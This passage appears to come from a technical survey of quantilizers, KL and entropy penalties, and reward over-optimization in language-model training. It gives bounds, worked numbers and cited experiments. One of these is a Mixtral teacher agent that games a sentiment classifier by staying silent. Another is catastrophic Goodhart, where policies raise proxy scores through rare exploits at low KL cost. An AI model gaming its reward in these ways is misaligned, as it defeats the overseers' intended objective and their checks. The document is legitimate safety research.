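Suppose one plan in 1,000 has a hidden value of −999 and all the others have a hidden value of +1. The hidden values average zero under the base distribution, so k = 0 and the demonstrations look harmless. A 10% quantilizer that includes the bad plan gets −999 one time in a hundred and +1 otherwise, for an average of −9, which is exactly the bound with c = 1. The average falls because the quantilizer makes the one large loss ten times as likely but can't do the same for all the small benefits that offset it in the base distribution.

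With no limit on c, the quantilizer has no guarantee, and Carey proves that only copying the base distribution is safe in the worst case. If hidden losses are limited but hidden benefits aren't, the best guarantee comes from either pure imitation or pure optimization. The theorem allows a single option to have any hidden loss, as long as the average under the base distribution is limited. Hidden benefits do need a limit for each option. A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* reverses this by saying the guarantee requires an upper limit on each option's hidden loss.

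These results also apply to the proportional sampler. Carey restates Taylor's proof that, for any policy, some possible hidden loss reduces its performance to at most the level guaranteed for the quantilizer with the same largest density ratio. In the worst case, then, the sampler does no better than a quantilizer with q = m/R_max.

Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks with deliberately poor rewards. In one, the designer wants a jointed robot to hop forward but rewards it for leaning forward, and a reinforcement learning agent learns to lean until it falls over. The quantilizers, which were networks that imitated the highest-scoring fraction of the human demonstrations, beat the reinforcement learning agents in all three tasks. Compared with a network that imitated all the demonstrations, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did clearly better on the hopping task, but the quantilizers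 did somewhat worse on a driving task and a pinball game. The theorem gives a guarantee only for the pinball task. The networks only approximate an exact quantilizer, so these experiments test the method more than the theorem.

MIRI also lists repeated decisions as a weakness. Two separate choices with q = 0.125 each can multiply a harm that depends on both by as much as 64, while choosing the pair at once with q = 0.125 multiplies it by at most 8. With a proportional sampler, sampling each part separately gives the same distribution as sampling the pair if the pair's reward is the product of the two rewards. But the effective q for the pair is still the product of the separate ones, so two independent choices among 1,000 plans like those in the example could multiply a joint harm by about 174,000.

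### Posteriors and the probability of the data

In the Bayesian case, the base distribution is the prior, the reward is the likelihood, and m is the overall probability of the data. If the data are discrete, such as test results or words, the likelihood is a probability and can't exceed 1, so the density ratio is at most 1/P(data). With continuous measurements this bound can fail, because the likelihood is then a probability density, which can exceed 1.

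In the earlier example with three theories, the observation had an overall probability of 0.19, so no theory could become more than 5.3 times as likely. The third theory gained the most, going from 10% to 37%.

The bound weakens quickly as data accumulate, because a longer record is less probable under every theory that doesn't predict it with certainty. If the same observation occurs 20 times in a row and the repetitions are independent, the record has a probability of about 0.00008 and the bound rises to about 12,500. For a dangerous false theory with a prior probability of one in 10,000, the upper limit on its posterior probability is then 1.25, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

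The posterior is still limited, for a different reason. The probability of the data is at least the true theory's prior times the probability that theory gave the data. So if a false theory fits the data no better than the true one, its probability can't grow by more than a factor of 1 divided by the true theory's prior, no matter how long the record is. If the third theory is true, that factor is 10, and the dangerous theory stays at or below one in 1,000. But if the dangerous theory had predicted all 20 observations with certainty, its posterior would be about 56%. Sampling adds no protection beyond what comes from the true theory's prior and how well the theories predict.

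It would also be strange to want a tight, quantilizer-style cap here, because people collect data so that a theory with a low prior can become almost certain if it is right, and the cap would prevent that. The LawZero safety case bounds the probability of a dangerous Predictor by a starting share times the factor by which training can raise it, which has the same form as Taylor's bound. But Bengio and colleagues rely on the argument that the constraints that make the Predictor accurate also penalize coordinated deception, not on keeping the Predictor close to a prior.

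### Does a KL penalty amount to quantilization?

Some participants in AI safety forums claim that fine-tuning a language model with a KL penalty is a kind of quantilization. Developers who do this start from a distribution that they consider reasonably safe and optimize it to a limited degree. On this view, the field adopted quantilization by accident, because developers added the penalty after models trained without it produced poor text.

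The analogy is right about the purpose of the two methods, but a KL penalty controls the average log density ratio rather than the largest ratio. With the 1,000 plans, a KL limit of 2.30 nats would allow a policy to choose the exploit up to 43% of the time, compared with 1% for the quantilizer with the same divergence. The commenter on *Explained Simply Quantilizers* correctly distinguishes the methods, saying that KL-constrained reinforcement learning and best-of-N sampling satisfy their own optimality criteria.

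A KL penalty does limit the density ratio if the reward is bounded. For rewards between 0 and 1, the optimal policy can make any option at most exp(1/T) times as likely as it is under the pretrained model. At T = 0.1 that limit is about 22,000, which corresponds to a q of about 0.00005. This guarantee offers little reassurance about harms that the pretrained model produces once in 20,000 texts.

With a yes-or-no reward, the claim is much closer to the truth. Suppose a verifier accepts a share p of the pretrained model's answers. At every temperature, the optimal policy makes each accepted answer less than 1/p times as likely as before. Its limit as T approaches zero, Dymetman's filtered model, is a quantilizer with q = p. This cap of 1/p is 2 if the model already solves a problem half the time and 10,000 if it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. Without a penalty for moving away from the pretrained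 model, the verifier's reward enforces no cap. Lambert notes in *Lecture 10* of his post-training course that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards also uses regularization, but with different best practices.

The number of training stages also matters. Forum participants point out that developers can run several stages and penalize each one only for departing from the previous stage's model, so the density ratios multiply. Sampling in proportion to reward a second time, with the first sampler as the new base distribution, raises the exploit's share from 41.7% to 99.7%. Repeating the 10% quantilizer raises it from 1% to 10%, but a quantilizer's worst-case density ratio is still easy to calculate. After n stages it is 1/q raised to the power n.

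A related forum claim is that conditioning on a high proxy reward has the same problems as KL-regularized training. This is true of the exact optimum with a yes-or-no reward, because the low-temperature limit is the same distribution as the conditioned model. Whether that distribution is safe depends on the threshold. Conditioning on a reward of at least 5 gives the exploit about 1% of the probability, but conditioning on a reward above 5 gives it 100%. A designer who fixes q knows the worst-case factor in advance, while one who fixes a threshold has to measure how much of the base distribution passes it to find that factor.

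A commenter on *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, the forum version of Korbak and colleagues' paper, argues that a conditional distribution is exactly what developers should want from a system meant to predict the world. The cap supports this when the condition is mild. If a pretrained model writes inoffensive text 80% of the time, conditioning on inoffensiveness makes no text more than 1.25 times as likely. But the model would almost never write a cure for cancer, so conditioning on one makes the cap very large.

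*Quantilizers and Generative Models* turns this into an objection to quantilizers themselves. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 needs ten draws to gain 3.3 bits of selection, and one that gains 20 bits needs about a million. These draws yield better options only by making rare options more likely, including any dangerous ones in the base distribution. A respondent to the post argues that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that search for the best option without a base distribution, not to make generative models safer, and that they are intended for cases where the base is safe and the task needs only light filtering.

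For such tasks, drawing samples and rejecting the low-scoring ones is enough to build an approximate quantilizer. A heavily selective quantilizer would need training, which a discussion in Forethought's newsletter calls an open problem. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

The draw-and-reject method can also work with several base distributions when it is unclear which are safe. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) uses k models and favours outputs in proportion to the sum of the s lowest probabilities the models assign them, so an output that only a few of the models would produce is rarely accepted. The method makes at most R attempts and abstains if all fail. A larger R reduces abstentions but increases risk, because it gives a rare harmful output more chances to appear, much as a smaller q does in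 a quantilizer. A proportional sampler could also abstain after R failed attempts. With R = 10 in the 1,000-plan example, it would abstain about 98% of the time and choose the exploit about 1% of the time.

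## Do entropy and KL penalties protect against a wrong reward?

A KL penalty protects against a wrong reward if the base distribution is safe and almost never produces options whose rewards are badly wrong. Otherwise the protection can be very weak, because a policy can make a rare disaster thousands of times more likely while its KL divergence from the base distribution stays small. In language models, an entropy bonus protects even less, because it pulls the policy towards random strings of text rather than a trained model.

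### What a KL limit guarantees

The guarantee follows from the theorem for a single choice. Let h(x) be the harm that option x does, choose any positive number t, and put t·h(x) in place of the log-reward at T = 1. No policy can score more than ln Z, so t·E_π[h] − KL(π‖μ) is at most ln E_μ[exp(t·h)]. Rearranging gives

E_π[h] ≤ (KL(π‖μ) + ln E_μ[exp(t·h)]) / t.

This is the Donsker–Varadhan formula written as an inequality. It holds for every policy, whatever reward produced it, and for every positive t, so we can use the t that gives the lowest bound. If harm is normally distributed under the base distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the lowest bound is σ√(2·KL). A policy within 2 nats of the base can then do at most two standard deviations more harm on average than the base does.

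The quantilizer's bound uses the average of h under μ, while this bound uses the average of exp(t·h), which a few extreme harms can dominate. Suppose the harm is a single disaster with a probability of one in a million under the base distribution. The table gives the smallest KL divergence a policy needs to raise that probability to each level shown.

| Probability of the disaster | Times likelier than under the base | KL divergence in nats |
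|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100 | 0.0004 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.006 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 100,000 | 1.06 |
| 50% | 500,000 | 6.2 |
| 100% | 1,000,000 | 13.8 |

The numbers are small because KL divergence multiplies the logarithm of each density ratio by the option's new probability. In the 1% row, the disaster contributes 0.01 × ln 10,000 = 0.092 nats, and the slightly lower probability of everything else subtracts 0.010. A 10% quantilizer has a KL divergence of 2.3 nats and can't give the disaster a probability above ten in a million, but a KL limit of 2.3 nats would allow a probability of 20%.

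These are worst cases. An optimal policy makes the disaster more likely only if the reward favours it, and the temperature determines how large the error in the reward has to be. For example, if T = 0.1 and all other options have equal rewards, the policy picks the disaster 1% of the time when r(x) overrates it by 0.92.

### Heavy-tailed errors

An error is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than any decaying exponential. The average of exp(t·h) is then infinite for every positive t, so the bound gives no finite limit. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that no other argument could give one in this case. They write the score that training optimizes as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. If U is heavy-tailed under the base distribution, there are policies with an average score as high as we like and a KL divergence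 as close to zero as we like.

To construct such a policy, they pick a high threshold and raise the total probability of all scores above it, leaving the relative probabilities on each side unchanged. If the chance of a score above x is 1/x³, this change raises the average score by about 15 in each row of the next table. The last column repeats the calculation for a light tail, where the chance is e^−x and the gain is about 10.

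| Threshold | New probability of exceeding it | KL divergence, tail 1/x³ | KL divergence, tail e^−x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 10.0 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.00003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, a policy can get the same gain from rarer, more extreme scores while moving ever closer to the base model. If V is light-tailed, the Donsker–Varadhan bound does apply to V, so such a policy has almost the same average true value as the base model. The score rises without limit while the true value doesn't improve. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. Their proof covers language models because the chosen tokens fully determine the text and the reward depends only on the finished text.

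They also prove that if V and X are light-tailed and independent under the base model, and V has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's average true value grows without limit as T falls. This holds because exp((V + X)/T) equals exp(V/T) times exp(X/T), and when V and X are independent, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of V. The policy therefore selects for true value exactly as it would with a perfect reward.

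The answer therefore depends largely on how heavy the tails of real reward models' scores are. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and one called Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each, and scored 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat with Starling. The rewards looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed, except that Starling's results on random tokens were ambiguous. Because random samples rarely reach the extreme tail, they also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. The best one had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the chat model. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the chat model and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it might have missed a heavier tail.

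Light tails haven't prevented over-optimization, in which the proxy score keeps rising while true value falls. Leo Gao and colleagues measured the effect in 2022, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists it among the common failures of training from human feedback. Kwa and colleagues think this happens because the independence assumption fails. In one of their examples, true value has a standard deviation of 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 for texts whose true value is within one unit of the average, and is zero for all others. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every true value. But extremely high scores come almost entirely from the texts near the average, so selecting for the score never raises the average true value above 1.

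The heavy-tailed theorem proves only that bad policies with high scores and low KL divergence exist, and other policies may score just as well. Under an ordinary KL penalty, Kwa and colleagues expect the score and the divergence to grow together, and V could still improve. They worry more about training that caps the divergence or keeps adjusting T to hold it at a target. Once the divergence reaches the cap or target, the policy can raise its score further by making its rare exploits more extreme, and it can make room for this by giving worse answers the rest of the time.

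A developer can rule out heavy tails by clipping the reward to a fixed range. This is harmless if extreme rewards are always errors. But trading profits really are heavy-tailed, and a trading system with clipped rewards would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a huge one if both fall below the range.

### Rewards chosen by an adversary

There is also a proof that favours regularization. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, imagine an adversary who sees the policy and then subtracts an amount Δ(x) from the log-reward of each option. A negative Δ(x) raises the log-reward. The adversary has to respect the constraint

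E_μ[exp(Δ/T)] ≤ 1.

For any permitted change Δ, the Donsker–Varadhan bound with h = Δ and t = 1/T gives E_π[Δ] ≤ T · KL(π‖μ). The policy's average altered log-reward, E_π[r − Δ], is therefore at least E_π[r] − T · KL(π‖μ), which is the regularized objective J(π). So J(π) is the policy's worst-case average over all the permitted changes, and the Boltzmann policy makes this worst case as high as possible because it maximizes J.

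With rewards of 1, 2 and 7, a uniform base and T = 1, the worst change for the proportional sampler sets all three rewards to 10/3, which makes its average log-reward ln(10/3) = 1.20. A maximizer's worst case is lower, at ln(7/3) = 0.85, because the adversary can divide the 7 by almost three if it raises the other two rewards enormously, and those increases don't help a policy that never picks those options. A uniform policy's worst case is 0.88.

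In both cases the adversary had to raise some rewards to lower others. Reducing one log-reward and leaving the rest alone would make the average of exp(Δ/T) exceed 1, which the constraint forbids. The permitted changes therefore exclude a very common mistake, where the reward is right for every option except one that it overrates.

We can account for such mistakes by subtracting T ln E_μ[exp(Δ/T)] from the guarantee. If the exploit among the previous section's 1,000 plans has a true reward of 1 instead of 1,000, the proportional sampler is guaranteed an average log-reward of 0.18. It actually gets 0.34, and the base distribution gets 0.16. But if the exploit's true log-reward is −1,000, the guarantee falls to about −999. This form of robustness helps against moderate errors spread over many options, but hardly at all when the reward misses a single disastrous option.

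The set also shrinks as T falls. Brekelmans and colleagues trained agents in a grid world with a reward of 5 for collecting a pill and −1 for stepping in water. The weakly regularized agent followed a nearly fixed route and was robust only to small changes in the rewards. Stronger regularization made agents robust to larger changes but lowered their regularized scores.

Eysenbach and Levine (2021) had proved a similar result for entropy bonuses in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, and they reached the odd conclusion that a maximum-entropy policy isn't robust for the reward it was trained on. In the example, the proportional sampler's average log-reward plus entropy is 2.30. This can't be a guaranteed minimum for the original rewards, because the average log-reward is only 1.50 even when nobody alters them. Brekelmans and colleagues remove the oddity by replacing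 the entropy bonus with a penalty on the KL divergence from a uniform distribution, which subtracts the maximum entropy, ln 3, and lowers the score to the guaranteed 1.20.

Eysenbach and Levine also consider changes in the environment. In one experiment, they trained a simulated robot to push a puck to a goal, then put a barrier in the way. The policy from ordinary reinforcement learning always took the same route and almost always hit the barrier. The maximum-entropy policy had learned many routes, some of which still worked. Their theorem for such changes requires training on a more pessimistic reward, which is essentially the logarithm of the original reward when the environment is equally random everywhere. They find this robustness only with fairly large entropy weights.

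*If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves that, for any set of rewards, maximum-entropy training can produce a policy with the best worst-case performance. The construction, the same one that made a fair die optimal, uses the logarithm of that policy's probabilities as the reward. It therefore requires finding the robust policy first, which is the difficult part.

### Entropy without a trained model

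Writing out the KL divergence shows what an entropy bonus lacks:

−KL(π‖μ) = H(π) + E_π[ln μ].

A KL penalty already contains an entropy bonus, since −KL(π‖μ) = H(π) + E_π[ln μ]. The second term favours options that have high probability under the base model μ. If μ is uniform, this term is constant and doesn't affect which policy is optimal.

That may be acceptable for a grid or a list of valid molecules. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^235 strings of 50 tokens, and almost all of them are gibberish. Suppose a trained model gives a sensible 50-token summary an average log-probability of −2 per token, and a random string of the same length −11 per token. At T = 0.05, the term T ln μ lowers the summary's score by 5 points and the random string's by 27.5. Without this term, only the reward model separates the two, and it learned from comparisons between texts that people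 might write.

*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) tested both penalties by training Pythia models to write short summaries, which GPT-4o-mini compared with reference summaries. Before reinforcement learning, the 1-billion-parameter model's summaries won 30–35% of these comparisons.

| Model size | Penalty | Learning rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | KL, weight 0.05 | 10⁻⁶ | Won 50–55% when well tuned |
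| 1 billion | Entropy, weights 0.01 to 0.5 | 10⁻⁶ | Over-optimized at every weight |
| 1 billion | Entropy, same weights | 10⁻⁷ | Won about 50%, but so did a run with no entropy bonus |
| 2.8 billion | KL, weight 0.05 | 10⁻⁶ | Improved on the starting model |
| 2.8 billion | Entropy, same weights | 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁸ | Over-optimized, never better than the starting model |

With the larger model, training with an entropy bonus failed at a learning rate 20 times lower than the one that worked with the KL penalty. Entropy fell and then settled in the successful runs, but rose in the over-optimized ones. Cutting PPO's clipping range from 0.2 to 0.0001, to limit each update more tightly, didn't help.

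Because entropy rose alongside the failures, Çağatan and Akgün also tried penalizing entropy. At its best setting, this worked about as well as the KL penalty for the smaller model, but no setting gave a stable improvement for the larger one. Rewarding or penalizing entropy changes how spread out the policy is without tying it to sensible text.

The experiments don't show precisely how large the difference is. Çağatan and Akgün ran each configuration only once, on models that are small by current standards. They also divided the entropy weight, but not the KL weight, by the length of the text. For a 50-token summary, their largest entropy weight was therefore 0.01 per nat, a fifth of the KL weight. A stronger entropy bonus might have restrained the policy more, though by pulling it towards random text. The KL weight also had to be chosen carefully, because small changes in it could lead to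 over-optimization.

The training data can provide some of the protection that an entropy bonus doesn't. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains a model on a fixed set of text pairs in which people preferred one text to the other. It uses the formula for the KL-regularized optimum to avoid training a separate reward model. Çağatan and Akgün derive SimPO, a popular variant with no reference model, from the entropy-regularized optimum in the same way, by letting the temperature depend on text length and adding a target margin between the two texts. SimPO often works well, and Çağatan and Akgün suggest that the fixed texts and the margin limit how far the model drifts. In online training, by contrast, the model generates its own texts and can move into regions where the reward model is unreliable. SimPO also over-optimized when the learning rate was high.

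### Staying close to an imitation

Developers usually train the base model to imitate people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that staying close to a good imitation doesn't guarantee staying close to the people it imitates.

Training an imitator of a trusted person makes KL(person‖imitator) small, but this doesn't limit KL(policy‖person), even for a policy close to the imitator. Suppose the person never takes a certain action, and the imitator gives it a probability of one in a million but otherwise matches the person exactly. KL(person‖imitator) is then a millionth of a nat, so the imitation is nearly perfect by the usual training objective. If a policy takes the action 1% of the time and otherwise matches the imitator, KL(policy‖imitator) is only 0.08 nats, but KL(policy‖person) is infinite.

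A careful imitator must give some probability to actions that the person it imitates would never take, because it has to allow for behaviour it hasn't seen. Cohen and colleagues prove this for an ideal Bayesian imitator, which averages over all programs that might have produced the person's behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. For any program that fits the data, there is a longer one that behaves identically until some event happens for the first time, and then pursues the reward without restraint. If the extra instructions take 20 bits, the longer program has about a millionth of the shorter one's weight, and no data from before the event can distinguish the two. Once the event happens, a policy can therefore behave like the longer program for the rest of its operation, with a total KL divergence from the imitator of at most about 14 nats over that period.

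More demonstrations help surprisingly little. The theorem relies on an event that is simple to describe and hasn't happened yet, and in any environment the simplest such event becomes more complex extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

They looked for the same effect in Mixtral-8x7B, a language model. An agent based on Mixtral played a teacher in a conversation, and an unmodified Mixtral played the student. The agent's reward was a sentiment classifier's rating of how positive the student's replies were. Instead of penalizing KL divergence, they strictly limited it to 10 or 20 nats over a conversation of 256 tokens. Ten nats is enough to raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to 76%.

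With 20 nats of KL divergence, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the divergence came from the first few silent turns. After those, Mixtral also predicted silence, so the agent could stay silent with little additional divergence. With 10 nats, the agent moved towards the same behaviour but couldn't fully sustain it. GPT-3.5-turbo preferred the unmodified model's teaching to the 20-nat agent's in 89% of comparisons, and to the 10-nat agent's in 85%.

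Lengthening the conversation without changing the limit on total divergence lowers the divergence per token, but it didn't make silence less frequent, and for the 20-nat agent silence became more frequent. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch the total divergence over a whole conversation instead of the average per token.

The experiment tests only part of the theory, and the behavior it produced, a teacher staying silent, isn't dangerous. Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian imitator, and Cohen and colleagues say they haven't shown that policies with near-maximal reward are generally simple. The result does support the claim that a modest amount of KL divergence is enough to switch an imitator into a simple pattern that people would rarely follow. Ten nats corresponds to one conversation in 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would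 repeatedly respond to a student with silence.

They propose a pessimistic imitator, which keeps a set of models that are still plausible given the data and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If the set contains the correct model of the person, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. A policy's KL divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the person, so limiting the first also limits the second. When the plausible models disagree, the lowest probabilities add up to less than one, and the imitator uses the remaining probability to ask for help. Cohen and colleagues cite a proof that these requests become rare over time. Nobody yet knows how to build a good approximation of this imitator, and they hesitate to rely on an ordinary ensemble of networks when a catastrophe is possible, because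 the ensemble might omit the correct model.

### Penalizing large density ratios

The pessimistic imitator changes the base distribution. Developers could instead change the penalty so that it grows faster when a rare option becomes much more likely. Total variation distance would be a worse penalty because it grows more slowly than KL divergence in such cases. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a total variation limit, only actions that maximize the faulty reward become more likely, even when the base policy is perfectly trustworthy.

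The χ² divergence does better, because it averages the square of the density ratio. Raising a one-in-a-million event to 1% gives a KL divergence of 0.08 but a χ² divergence of 100. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

E_π[h] ≤ E_μ[h] + √(χ²(π, μ) · Var_μ(h)).

This bound requires only that harm has a finite variance under the base distribution, so it still works for some heavy tails. With the 1/x³ tail, moving the threshold from 1,000 to 100,000 cuts the KL divergence from 0.15 to 0.0024 but raises the χ² divergence from 100,000 to 10 million.

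The 10% quantilizer and the proportional sampler from the previous section have almost the same KL divergence, but their χ² divergences are 9 and 173. A χ² limit of 9 would still allow the probability of a one-in-a-million disaster to rise to 0.3%. This is far above the quantilizer's maximum of ten in a million, but well below the 20% that the matching KL limit allows.

Adding a χ² penalty doesn't by itself keep the divergence small. The proportional sampler maximizes an objective with a χ² penalty, but in this example the penalty's weight is too low to keep the exploit rare. The practical evidence is mixed. According to Çağatan and Akgün, Huang and colleagues proposed in 2025 to replace DPO's KL term with χ² regularization. Huang's group reported that performance held up over several passes through the data, while DPO collapsed after one. Çağatan and Akgün tried to reproduce this result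 but couldn't.

Soft best-of-n sampling limits the ratio directly. It draws n options from the base distribution and picks one at random, with probabilities that favour higher rewards. Like keeping the best of n draws, this can't make any option more than n times as likely as it was under the base distribution. Suppose it draws ten of the 1,000 plans and picks among them in proportion to reward. It chooses the exploit about 1% of the time and a good plan 29% of the time, compared with 41.7% and 20.8% for the exact proportional sampler. With 1,000 draws, the exploit's share rises to about 32%, and as n grows further the method approaches the exact sampler, so the cruder approximation is safer in this example.
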